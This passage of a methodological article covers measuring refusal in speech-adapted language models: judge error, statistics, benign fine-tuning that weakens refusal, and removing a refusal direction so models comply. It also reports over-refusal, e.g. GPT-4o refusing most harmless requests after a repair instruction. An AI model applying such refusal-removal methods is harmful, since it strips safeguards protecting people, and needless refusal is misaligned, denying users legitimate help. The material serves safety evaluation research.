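The 19 lost refusals need not have produced any harmful answers. When the 24 misheard requests were typed, the model refused all but one. If it gave a harmful answer to that one, but gave harmless answers to other questions in all 20 spoken cases it didn't refuse, refusals would fall from 23 to 4 and harmful answers from 1 to 0.

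Reporting only the 6.25-point gap as the true effect of speech would be wrong, because the 176 prompts are those the model heard correctly, not a random sample. The 24 misheard prompts might contain more chemical names, or come mostly from one voice. If safety training also covered those names less well, the model might have refused fewer of these prompts even if it had heard them clearly. Dropping them would then make speech look safer than it is. If the misheard prompts were unusually easy to refuse, dropping them would make speech look less safe than it is.

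When the prompts were typed, the model refused 95.8 percent of the misheard ones and 94.9 percent of the others. The two groups therefore show no sign of differing in difficulty as text, though they could still differ as speech.

Reporting only the 15-point gap would also mislead, because it would suggest a large loss of refusal in cases where the model may have heard a harmless question. But that gap describes what users would experience, since they can't choose to speak only requests the model will hear correctly. The evaluator should report both gaps, along with the number of misheard prompts, their categories and the voices used.

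The evaluator can also re-record the 24 misheard requests in a clearer voice and repeat the typed and spoken comparison. If the model then hears 20 of them correctly and refuses 18 of those, the safety loss on those requests was probably due to mishearing. If it refuses only 10 of the 20, the 6.25-point gap was too low an estimate of the safety loss.

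## Scoring the answers and estimating the uncertainty

A misheard request often gets a reply about something else. If the only labels are "safe" and "harmful", that reply has to go under one of them, and the choice can reverse the sign of the speech-input effect. Evaluators need at least three labels:

- **Refusal:** the reply declines the request.
- **Harmful answer:** the reply gives help with the harmful request.
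- **Irrelevant or incoherent answer:** the reply neither declines the request nor addresses it.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) adds a fourth label for replies that agree to a request but provide nothing harmful.

### What the third label changes

Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, scored safety and relevance separately. They tested speech models on 180 harmful questions, which 15 people had read aloud, and measured helpfulness on 100 harmless ones. When asked about ways to launder money, a model gave advice about lending money, and they labelled that reply safe but irrelevant.

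These are their results for SpeechGPT, in percent. The "unsafe and relevant" row is calculated from the others:

| | Typed | Spoken | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 53.3 | 61.3 | +8.0 |
| Relevant | 97.8 | 73.9 | −23.9 |
| Safe and relevant | 53.3 | 43.9 | −9.4 |
| Unsafe and relevant | 44.5 | 30.0 | −14.5 |
| Helpful (harmless questions) | 92.0 | 63.0 | −29.0 |

Peri and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the reply is both unsafe and relevant. By that rule, the speech-input effect is −14.5 points. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) uses a much stricter rule that counts anything except a direct refusal, including a misunderstanding, as a success for the attacker. If we treat SpeechGPT's safe and relevant replies as refusals, the stricter rule gives an effect of +9.4 points for the same replies.

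Neither number is good evidence about refusal. Among the relevant replies, 54 percent were safe when the question was typed and 59 percent when it was spoken, so there is no sign that SpeechGPT refused less often when it understood the question. Most of the change seems to come from poor hearing, which would also explain the drop in helpfulness. (Some irrelevant replies may have been evasions, because the scoring instructions counted a deliberate change of subject as irrelevant.)

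The smaller SALMONN's irrelevant replies cause the same problem on typed prompts. Yang and colleagues scored replies only as harmful or not, so we can't tell how much of the model's apparent safety gain over Vicuna-7B comes from irrelevant ones.

A refusal rate without the third label can mislead in the other direction. *TukaBench* (2026) compares typed prompts in English and several African languages. Llama-4-Maverick's refusals fell 19 points, from 79.1 percent in English to 60.1 percent in the African languages, but its harmful answers rose only 4.8 points, from 17.1 to 21.9 percent. The other replies were off target or showed no sign that the model had understood.

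### Choosing a judge

The judge that takes the least compute is a program that searches each reply for stock refusals. The one in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the reply has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. It would count the advice about lending money as a success and miss a reply that says "I'm sorry" but then gives the instructions.

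Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier are language models that their developers trained as judges. Llama Guard looks for unsafe content, while the HarmBench classifier decides whether the reply does what the harmful request asked. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 pairs of prompts and replies. The last column here is calculated from their error rates:

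| Judge | Agreement with experts (%) | Harmless replies marked harmful (%) | Harmful replies missed (%) | A true 20-point effect would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0 | 64.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0 | 9.0 | 60.9 | 6.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3 | 26.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt | 90.7 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

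Suppose the true harmful-response rate is *H*, and the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless replies and misses a share *m* of harmful ones. Then:

measured rate = *H*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *H*)*f*

If *f* and *m* are the same in two runs, the difference between their measured rates is the true effect multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*). A poor judge therefore shrinks both the measured adaptation effect and the measured speech-input effect.

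These figures depend on the test data. A third of the 300 pairs came from a set of benign prompts, and a phrase matcher marks any ordinary answer as harmful, so it would probably do better on harmful prompts alone. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.74 for matching on the opening words of the reply, tested on human-labelled HarmBench replies. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which used 2,000 hand-labelled replies, the HarmBench classifier was the most accurate open judge.

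Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a later version than either in the table. They cite agreement with human judges (Cohen's kappa) of 0.747 for text models and 0.801 for Gemini-1.5-Pro, but these figures come from their earlier study of text attacks. They also warn that false positives may have raised their rates slightly.

#### When the judge's errors differ between runs

A judge whose error rates differ between typed and spoken replies can create an apparent effect of speech input where none exists. Suppose a model answers 20 percent of requests harmfully whether the reply is typed or spoken, and the judge misses 10 percent of the harmful answers in both cases. If the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless typed replies but 15 percent of the harmless spoken ones, the measured rates of harmful answers are 22 and 30 percent, an 8-point difference due entirely to the judge's errors.

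Such a difference is plausible because replies to speech often look unlike replies to text. They may restate the question before refusing, or discuss a misheard version of it in words that sound dangerous next to the original. Ceccatelli and colleagues checked their judge against two people on 180 replies, most of them to spoken requests that mixed languages or contained invented words. Agreement was 92.2 percent when the request mixed English with another language, but 76.7 percent when it mixed two other languages. The two people also agreed with each other less often on the second kind, so some of those replies were hard to classify. Almost all the disagreement was over whether a reply was harmful or off topic. Refusals and harmful answers were confused in only 0.6 percent of comparisons.

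A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the reply, which matters for the adaptation effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several judges with 6,642 human labels. On replies to unmodified harmful prompts, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was about 45 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent for a larger Gemma model. These figures understate accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, but the gap between models is still a reason for caution. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that many claims about relative safety are based on rates that were never comparable.

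The remedy is to have people label a random sample of replies from each of the three runs, without telling them which model wrote a reply or whether the request was spoken. This gives *f* and *m* for each run, and rearranging the formula gives a corrected rate:

*H* = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

If the sample contains equal numbers of answers with each judge label, as Ceccatelli and colleagues' sample did, the evaluator first has to reweight it to match the original proportions.

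### Benign twins and an entry gate

A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers. To detect such a model, an evaluator can pair each harmful prompt with a benign twin, a harmless request on the same topic. Yang and colleagues paired a question about manufacturing illegal drugs with one about preventing their manufacture, though they used the pairs only to study activations. Chao and colleagues published 100 such pairs.

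The benign twins should go through the same three runs as the harmful prompts. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports both the harmful-response rate and the share of benign requests refused. Its judge doesn't count a partial answer, a caveat or a reasonable clarifying question as a refusal. Cohen's kappa between the judge and human labels was 0.813 for benign requests and 0.858 for harmful ones.

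Comparing a model's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of their harmless twins shows how well it tells the two apart. When Ceccatelli and colleagues tested models with spoken requests in a single language, SALMONN refused 72.0 percent of the harmful requests and 61.8 percent of the harmless twins, a gap of 10.2 points. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 66.4 percent and 35.0 percent, a gap of 31.4 points. SALMONN would look slightly safer if only the harmful requests were counted.

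A repair can cause the same problem. Ceccatelli and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to restate unclear requests in English and confirm the user's intent before answering. Its rate of harmful answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, while its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 78.5 points, to 89.3 percent. With the instruction, it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones.

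Foo and Lee's screening test works as an entry requirement because it covers both harmful and benign prompts. A model must refuse at least 70% of the harmful prompts and answer at least 80% of the benign ones. Qwen2.5-Omni, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio passed. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral failed because they refused only 68% and 60% of the harmful prompts, respectively. Foo and Lee still report results for both models but mark them as having failed.

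The 0.70 cut-off separates models less sharply than it seems to. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 41 prompts, a rate of 0.68, so its test probably had about 60 prompts. With so few, the rate has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.06, and a second sample could easily have put the model above 0.70.

An evaluator measuring the adaptation effect should apply the gate only to the backbone. Applying it to the adapted model would remove the models that speech adaptation had damaged most, making the training look harmless.

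### Repeated attempts at the same question

Qwen-7B-Chat gave harmful answers in 7.09 percent of attempts at Yang and colleagues' framed questions, which came with the instruction to give detailed steps. If every attempt had the same independent risk, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer in five attempts would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0709)⁵, or 30.8 percent. The observed share was 21.81 percent, so the model repeatedly gave harmful answers to a smaller set of questions.

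This concentration also explains why the sign of SALMONN-13B's adaptation effect depends on whether harm is measured per attempt or per question. The reversal is larger on plain typed questions than on the framed ones. On the plain questions, the effect is +17.60 points per attempt (38.86 percent against 21.26 for Vicuna-13B) but −3.33 points per question (45.43 against 48.76). Among the questions that drew at least one harmful answer from a given model, about 86 percent of attempts were harmful for SALMONN, compared with 44 percent for Vicuna.

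Counting a question as a failure if any of its five answers is judged harmful also increases false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers, independently each time, it will flag at least one of five harmless answers almost 10 percent of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that this especially inflates the scores of attacks that try many variations of a prompt and keep any success.

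Repeated attempts also make it easy to underestimate the uncertainty. Five attempts at each of 350 questions give 1,750 replies, but replies to the same question are not independent. Qwen2-Audio's adaptation effect on the framed questions, measured per attempt, is 3.84 points. Its standard error is about 1.0 point if we treat all the replies as independent. It rises to about 1.4 points if we assume that the risk varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a common model for varying probabilities, and fit that distribution to the published rates.

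With five attempts per question, the correct standard error can be at most √5 (about 2.2) times the naive one. With more attempts the ratio can be higher, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, cites cases where it exceeds three. Extra attempts make the rate for each question more precise, but only adding questions reduces the uncertainty that comes from which ones happened to be in the test.

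### Comparing the same prompts in pairs

Counting questions, Qwen2-Audio's adaptation effect on the framed prompts is 6.67 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of 350 questions, the standard error would be:

√[(0.2848 × 0.7152 + 0.2181 × 0.7819) / 350] ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 0.3 to 13.1 points. That barely excludes zero. (The published rates average three runs, which removes a little of the chance variation between replies but adds no questions.)

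Both models answered the same questions, however, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. McNemar's test does this using only the questions on which the outcome changed. Let *b* be the number that were safe with the backbone and harmful with the adapted model, and *c* the number that changed the other way. If adaptation had no effect, *b* and *c* should differ only by chance. The test statistic is:

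(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level. The effect itself is (*b* − *c*)/*n* for *n* questions. Yang and colleagues publish only totals, but two invented sets of changes are both consistent with an effect of about 6.6 points:

| | Safe to harmful (*b*) | Harmful to safe (*c*) | Standard error (points) | Test statistic | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
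| Few questions changed | 35 | 12 | 1.9 | 11.3 | 0.0008 |
| Many questions changed | 70 | 47 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.03 |

The net change is 23 questions in both rows, but the evidence is much stronger in the first. Pairing helps most when the two models give unsafe answers to the same questions, as one would expect of a backbone and a model built from it.

McNemar's test requires a single yes or no for each question in each run. If the model answers each question several times, the evaluator can instead calculate the share of harmful answers to each question in both runs and take the difference, *d*. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired standard error as √(Var(*d*)/*n*), a formula from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). The same calculation works for the speech-input effect, using the adapted model's replies to typed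 and spoken questions.

The paired formula also gives a rough idea of how many prompts a test needs. If 15 percent of outcomes change between two runs, the standard error is about √(0.15/*n*). With the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, the standard error is 3.9 points, so an effect below about 8 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 600 prompts, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

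### Resampling prompts and voices

Once a test has several voices as well as several attempts, resampling is easier than finding the right formula. The evaluator builds thousands of artificial data sets from the real one and sees how much the results vary:

1. Draw as many prompts as there were in the test, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the voices in the same way.
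3. Keep all the replies to each drawn prompt together, including its typed replies from both models and its spoken replies in the drawn voices.
4. Recalculate the three harmful-response rates, the two effects and their total.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the values for each effect is its interval.

Mistakes are most likely in step 3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because different wordings of one question are not independent. Translations and repeated attempts are not independent either. The paper cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. As a check, it also compares two samples from the same model. An evaluator could similarly run the backbone twice and confirm that the "effect" between the two runs is close to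 zero.

Resampling voices treats them as a random factor, but three or four voices are too few for the resulting interval to be reliable. With so few, it is better to resample only the prompts and report each voice separately.

Each effect needs its own interval, but their errors are correlated because both effects are calculated from the adapted model's typed rate. To claim that one effect is larger than the other, the evaluator should calculate the difference between them in every artificial data set and report an interval for that difference. A significant result for only one of the effects is not enough to support the claim.

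Even a very narrow interval covers only the uncertainty that the resampling included. In Foo and Lee, Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal score dropped by 7.10, with an interval of 6.93 to 7.28. With naturally worded benign prompts, the drop was 1.79, a difference about 30 times the interval's margin of error.

### Rates near 0 and 100 percent

In *JALMBench*, GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 2 of 246 typed requests (0.8 percent) and 8 of the spoken ones (3.3 percent). The spoken rate is about four times the typed rate, but both counts are small. The usual interval of two standard errors on either side of the typed rate runs from −0.3 to 1.9 percent, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval, which Ceccatelli and colleagues use for their harmful-response rates, stays within the possible range and runs from 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

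With so few harmful answers, McNemar's test should use exact binomial probabilities instead of the formula above. The totals allow only three possibilities. If both requests that succeeded when typed also succeeded when spoken, six outcomes changed, all towards harm, and the *p*-value is 0.03. If one of the two became safe, it is 0.07, and if both did, it is 0.11. The effect of speech input is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if both requests also succeeded when spoken.

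An observed rate of zero is also uncertain. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Gemini-1.5-Pro gave no harmful answers to Yang and colleagues' 350 plain typed questions, so by this rule its true rate of harmful answers is probably below about 0.9 percent.

Rates near 0 or 100 percent also have less room to move. Vicuna-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 80.86 percent of the framed questions, so speech adaptation could have added at most 19.14 points. Tripling the odds of a harmful answer raises a rate of 1 percent by about 2 points, but a rate of 50 percent by 25 points.

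Comparisons between models with very different starting rates may therefore be fairer on the log-odds scale, where a rate *H* becomes ln[*H*/(1 − *H*)]. The two effects still add up to the total on this scale, but their shares can change. Qwen2-Audio's per-attempt rates with the detailed-steps instruction are 7.09 percent for the text model, 10.93 for typed prompts and 28.11 for spoken ones. The adaptation effect is 18 percent of the total when measured in percentage points and 29 percent when measured in log-odds. Percentage points better measure how many more harmful answers users would get, so they should remain the main result.

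## Detecting weight damage that appears only on spoken prompts

When a model is first adapted to speech, one of the four rates can't be measured because the backbone can't process spoken prompts. An evaluator can measure all four if the model already accepted speech before the training being tested. This happens when someone fine-tunes a finished speech model, training it further on their own data, or when a developer trains in stages and saves a copy in between.

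### The four-cell comparison

| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | *H*(before, typed) | *H*(before, spoken) |
| After the training | *H*(after, typed) | *H*(after, spoken) |

Each column gives the change on one form of input, and subtracting one change from the other gives the extra damage on speech:

typed change = *H*(after, typed) − *H*(before, typed)

spoken change = *H*(after, spoken) − *H*(before, spoken)

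difference of differences = spoken change − typed change

The result also equals the number of points by which training changed the speech-input effect. A positive value means training increased harmful answers more on spoken prompts than on typed ones.

This can separate the two invented models that three rates could not tell apart, one with a faulty projector and one with damaged backbone weights. Suppose the developer trained the projector first, with the backbone frozen, and saved that version:

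| | Typed, before and after | Spoken, before and after | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty projector | 5 → 8 | 37 → 40 | 0 |
| Damaged backbone weights | 5 → 8 | 7 → 40 | 30 |

Harmful spoken requests already succeeded with the faulty projector before backbone training began. With the damaged weights, nearly all the harm appeared during the later stage, and testing with typed prompts would have revealed only 3 points of it.

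Outsiders rarely have such intermediate copies. But if a model keeps its LoRA weights separate, they can switch those weights off and play clips to the original backbone with the trained projector still attached. This is only a rough substitute for the missing cell, because the projector may have learned to work with the LoRA weights on. They would have to check that the model can still repeat the requests with the weights off.

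A difference of differences can also have other causes. Training on speech may improve a model's hearing, so that it gives harmful answers to requests it used to misunderstand. Repeating the hearing check on both versions of the model would reveal this. Unequal starting rates can also produce a difference. If harmful answers start at 1 percent for typed prompts and 20 percent for spoken ones, and training triples the odds of both, the difference of differences is 21 percentage points, but zero in log-odds.

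As with the simpler effects, the standard error comes from calculating the difference of differences for each request.

### Harmless training that weakened refusal

Roh and colleagues tested three finished speech models on spoken prompts before and after further training. One Google TTS system read all 520 AdvBench instructions aloud in a single voice, so the results may not hold for other voices. The HarmBench classifier judged the replies. Before further training, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.62 percent of the instructions, Audio Flamingo 3 to 7.69 percent and Qwen2.5-Omni to 0.19 percent (one instruction).

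Roh and colleagues' main training set contained 6,083 factual questions, such as "When was the polio vaccine developed?", recorded by speakers from 11 English accent regions. They suspected that some harmless questions would do more damage than others. They represented each question and each harmful prompt as a vector, ranked the questions by their distance from the nearest harmful prompt, and trained on the closest 25, 50 or 75 percent. They repeated this with vectors that captured different properties, and trained on random selections of the same sizes for comparison.

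These are some of the results for Kimi-Audio, as percentages of spoken AdvBench instructions that got a harmful answer:

| Training questions | 25% of the set | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 |
| Closest according to the model's own encoder | 58.08 | 30.00 | 34.62 |
| Closest in the meaning of the transcript | 87.12 | 27.50 | 16.92 |
| Closest in sound | 34.62 | 1.54 | 19.23 |

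The well-known figure of 87.12 percent is the highest of 15 results for Kimi-Audio in the main comparison. Training on the same number of randomly chosen questions produced only four more harmful answers than before training. Training on harmless speech can therefore severely damage refusal, but whether it does depends heavily on which questions are used.

The pattern is also irregular. Adding more harmless questions to the most damaging selection lowered the rate from 87.12 to 16.92 percent, while the largest random selection raised it to 32.69 percent. Adding café noise to the most damaging selection resulted in a rate of only 0.96 percent after training. On SafetyBench, a set of 939 other harmful prompts, the model that reached 87.12 percent on AdvBench rose only from 14.16 to 26.30 percent. Roh and colleagues give one result per condition, so we can't tell how much a second training run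 with the same data would differ.

General damage to the models does not explain the loss of refusal. Roh and colleagues gave a spoken reasoning test to one badly affected version of each model. Kimi-Audio lost 5.3 points of accuracy and Audio Flamingo 3 lost 4.0, while Qwen2.5-Omni gained 0.7. The same version of Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 65.58 percent of the AdvBench instructions.

### Training on speech and on transcripts

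To see whether sound itself mattered, Roh and colleagues trained two of the models again on transcripts of the selected questions, with the same settings and number of steps. Kimi-Audio's training software requires audio, so they left it out. With the 25 percent of questions closest in meaning to harmful prompts, the harmful-response rates on spoken AdvBench instructions were:

| Model | Before (%) | After training on speech (%) | After training on transcripts (%) |
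|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 20.19 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 9.42 | 16.35 |

Training on speech weakened Audio Flamingo 3's refusals, while training on transcripts strengthened them. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training did damage, and training on transcripts did more.

Roh and colleagues attribute this to how each model connects sound to its backbone. In their account, Audio Flamingo 3's projector compresses speech into a region far from the one where text training established refusal. Later training on speech disturbs this poorly protected region, while training on text does not. Qwen2.5-Omni keeps speech and text closer together, so training on text can damage refusal of both spoken and written prompts.

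This account fits the results, but two models cannot establish it. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was five times as high for Qwen2.5-Omni as for Audio Flamingo 3, and ten times as high for Kimi-Audio. A stronger test would vary the projector and keep the backbone and training settings fixed.

### What a frozen encoder shows

The audio encoders stayed frozen in all these experiments, so the change must lie in the projector or the backbone.

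Roh and colleagues write that they trained only the backbone, which would rule out the projector. Their training details support this for Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, where they added LoRA weights to the attention and feed-forward layers. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they added them to "all linear layers of the Thinker module", the part of the model that generates text. This would include a connecting layer if the software defines that layer as part of the module. Roh and colleagues describe the encoder's output in this model as passing directly to the backbone, whereas Foo and Lee intervene at a projector in the same model.

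An evaluator can locate the change by playing the same clip to both versions of the model and comparing the vectors that enter the backbone's first layer. If the vectors match exactly, the change is in the backbone.

That still doesn't make it a speech-only fault, because typed prompts pass through the backbone as well. Roh and colleagues nevertheless warn that "standard text-based evaluations cannot detect the resulting vulnerability". But they tested the trained models only on spoken harmful prompts, which leaves half the table empty for Kimi-Audio's worst result:

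| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Before | not reported | 4.62 |
| After | not reported | 87.12 |

This warning has not been tested. If the typed rate also rose from a few percent to 85 percent, an ordinary text test would easily reveal the damage. If the typed rate stayed at a few percent, the warning is correct, and this would be a striking case of hidden damage.

The transcript experiment doesn't fill the gap, because it changes the form of the training data but still uses spoken test prompts. Audio Flamingo 3's rate of 2.12 percent after training on transcripts also doesn't rule out the reverse problem, in which the model became worse at refusing typed prompts but not spoken ones.

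Some evidence suggests that damage can depend on the form of the input. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* similarly reports that the safety of text models trained on harmless data in nine languages varied with both the training language and the test language. General ability can also differ between text and speech. After Cuervo and colleagues accounted for forgetting, the mismatch between text and speech still explained about 56 percent of the remaining variation in speech scores. Neither result concerns spoken refusals, so they make Roh and colleagues' claim plausible but do not confirm it.

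### An experiment with all four rates

In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, a later paper by the group that wrote *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that typed prompts revealed more damage than clips played alone. They were trying to make speech models safer. In one experiment they froze the encoder and fine-tuned the language model on 1,400 spoken questions, some harmful and some benign, paired with safe answers. Each clip came with a typed instruction such as "Answer the question in the audio."

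They then tested the models on typed questions, on clips alone, and on clips with a typed instruction. The rates below are percentages of attempts, and the last column is calculated from them:

| Model and spoken format | Typed, before and after | Spoken, before and after | Difference of differences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, clip alone | 10.93 → 36.11 | 6.17 → 19.83 | −11.52 |
| Qwen2-Audio, clip with instruction | 10.93 → 36.11 | 28.11 → 19.66 | −33.63 |
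| Qwen2.5-Omni, clip alone | 13.09 → 24.00 | 8.63 → 12.74 | −6.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, clip with instruction | 13.09 → 24.00 | 10.00 → 34.00 | +13.09 |

Training on audio made both models less safe on typed questions. Testing Qwen2-Audio only on clips with an instruction would have shown an improvement of 8.45 points and missed a loss of more than 25 points on text. Roh and colleagues describe the opposite kind of hidden damage.

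For Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign depends on whether the clip came with an instruction. The version with an instruction is probably the fairer comparison, because the typed questions may have included one too. Qwen2-Audio's starting rate of 10.93 percent matches its rate on the framed typed questions in the group's 2024 study, and those questions ended with a request for detailed steps. If the typed questions were the same here, the first and third rows reflect a change in wording as well as the change from text to speech, because the clips played alone had no such request. The wording did stay the same throughout training.

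The choice of scale also matters for Qwen2-Audio. The odds of a harmful answer rose by a factor of 4.6 on typed questions and 3.8 on clips alone, so the damage was about equal when measured in odds. The odds fell on clips with an instruction, so the contrast between those clips and the other two forms doesn't depend on the scale.

Training on audio does not always weaken refusal. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on only the first token of each reply, which was "I" (as in "I'm sorry") for harmful questions. Its harmful response rates fell to 1.43 percent on typed questions, 1.31 percent on audio clips alone and 2.63 percent on clips with an instruction. However, its refusals of benign questions rose from 1.31 to 10.11 percent.

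### Measuring refusal inside the model

Harmful-response rates show that refusal has failed, and a model's internal activations may help explain how. The usual method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 text chat models.

An activation is a list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer and one position in the prompt. The method involves calculating a direction, measuring activations along it, and changing those activations.

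The direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(benign)

Dividing *r* by its length gives a direction *u* of length 1. The projection of an activation *h* is the dot product *h* · *u*, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction. To remove the direction, subtract that part:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

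In a two-dimensional example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *u* = (1, 0), the projection of *h* onto *u* is 3, and removing that component leaves (0, 4).

A difference between two averages can reflect any difference between the prompts, such as length or phrasing. Arditi and colleagues therefore calculated a candidate direction at every layer and at every position after the user's instruction. They chose one by testing whether removing it stopped refusals of harmful prompts and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Llama-3 8B wrote a defamatory article about a president when they removed the direction, and Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga when they added it.

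A projection alone shows that two things vary together. Adding and removing the direction shows whether the model uses it.

### Where refusal of speech depends on the backbone

Foo and Lee applied the method to speech with 588 pairs of harmful and benign prompts in 14 categories of harm. They calculated directions on some categories and tested them on clips from others, so a direction that only matched the topics it was calculated from would fail the test. At each layer they removed the direction calculated for that layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the same direction at every layer.

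Their refusal score compares the first tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I'm" or "Sorry", with those that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two total probabilities:

*G* = ln[*P*(refusal opening) / *P*(compliant opening)]

A score of 6.85, the average for Qwen2.5-Omni on the harmful test clips, means that a refusal opening was roughly 940 times as likely as a compliant one. These are the changes when they intervened:

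| Intervention in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|
| Remove the direction at the projector | −0.013 |
| Remove 16 directions together at the projector | −0.14 |
| Remove the direction at backbone layer 8 | −0.10 |
| At layer 14 | −2.51 |
| At layer 16 | −7.10 |
| At layer 17 | −9.19 |
| At layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Set the encoder's whole output to zero | −4.7 |

Removing random directions changed the score by no more than 0.02. Foo and Lee removed the layer-16 direction and then restored each prompt's original value along it, which recovered 95 percent of the lost score. Adding the direction to benign prompts raised their score by 7.24.

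Removing directions at the projector had only a small effect, but the projector could still carry the request in a more complicated pattern than those directions capture. Setting the encoder output to zero lowered the score by 4.7, which confirms that the model was using the audio, although this test covered only 16 clips.

The most useful result on speech-only damage is the transfer between text and speech, which was 0.99 for the typed direction on spoken prompts and 0.73 for the speech direction on typed prompts. Typed and spoken refusals in this model therefore share much of their mechanism. Training that destroyed the shared part should weaken both, so the damage would also be visible on typed prompts. For damage to appear only on speech, the shared part would have to survive while speech stopped activating it.

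This inference is limited because Foo and Lee examined only one version of each model and did not study what training changes. Their main clips were all word-for-word readings of text prompts, so the model might transcribe the speech internally and then refuse as it would a text prompt. The effect was still 0.75 of its original size when the requests were paraphrased, so shared wording can't fully explain it.

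#### How much the direction controls

When Foo and Lee calculated the layer-16 direction using naturally phrased benign prompts, removing it had much less effect (−1.79). From a starting score of 6.85, a change of that size would still leave a refusal opening about 160 times as likely as a compliant one. The effect at layer 16 was still far larger than at layer 8 (0.03), so the evidence for the effect's location is stronger than the evidence for its size.

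Foo and Lee also counted how many refusals became harmful answers when they removed the direction:

| Model | Starting score | Change in score | Share of refusals that became harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 0.75 |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 0.49 |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 0.10 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0.00 |

Voxtral had failed their entry test. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio started with higher scores, so they may still have tended to refuse after the drop. Foo and Lee took the starting scores and the changes from separate runs, so this explanation is uncertain.

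In the experiment, a projection at layer 8 could separate harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly, but removing the direction there barely affected refusal. So even if a fine-tuned model's activations still separate the two kinds of prompt, the model may not use the distinction when it answers.

### Interpreting a weaker refusal signal after training

Roh and colleagues used projections to argue that fine-tuning suppresses refusal. Unlike Foo and Lee, they computed their direction from harmful prompts only, subtracting the average activation for prompts that the original model answered from the average for those it refused.

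In Audio Flamingo 3, which refused 480 prompts and answered 40, the average projection at layer 26 fell from about 186 to about 34 in the version with a harmful-response rate of 20.19 percent, and to about 8 in a version with a rate of 32.12 percent. After training on transcripts with the same 25 percent of questions, both the projection and the refusal rate stayed close to their original values.

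The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is much weaker. The original model answered only one of 520 prompts, so the average for answered prompts is the activation for that single prompt, and anything peculiar about its topic or wording becomes part of the supposed refusal direction. The projections also don't track how often the models gave harmful answers. They fell from about 310 to 37 after training on speech and to 42 after training on transcripts, yet the speech-trained model gave harmful answers less often (9.42 against 16.35 percent). It still avoided a harmful answer to nine out of ten prompts after its projection had fallen by nearly 90 percent.

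#### When the direction itself moves

Roh and colleagues calculated each direction once, in the original model, and applied it to the trained versions. But training can change the direction. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recalculated it at intervals while fine-tuning three text models. In all three, it moved steadily away from where it started, most sharply early in training, and it moved strongly in the layers closest to the output. Layer 26 of 28 is also close to the output.

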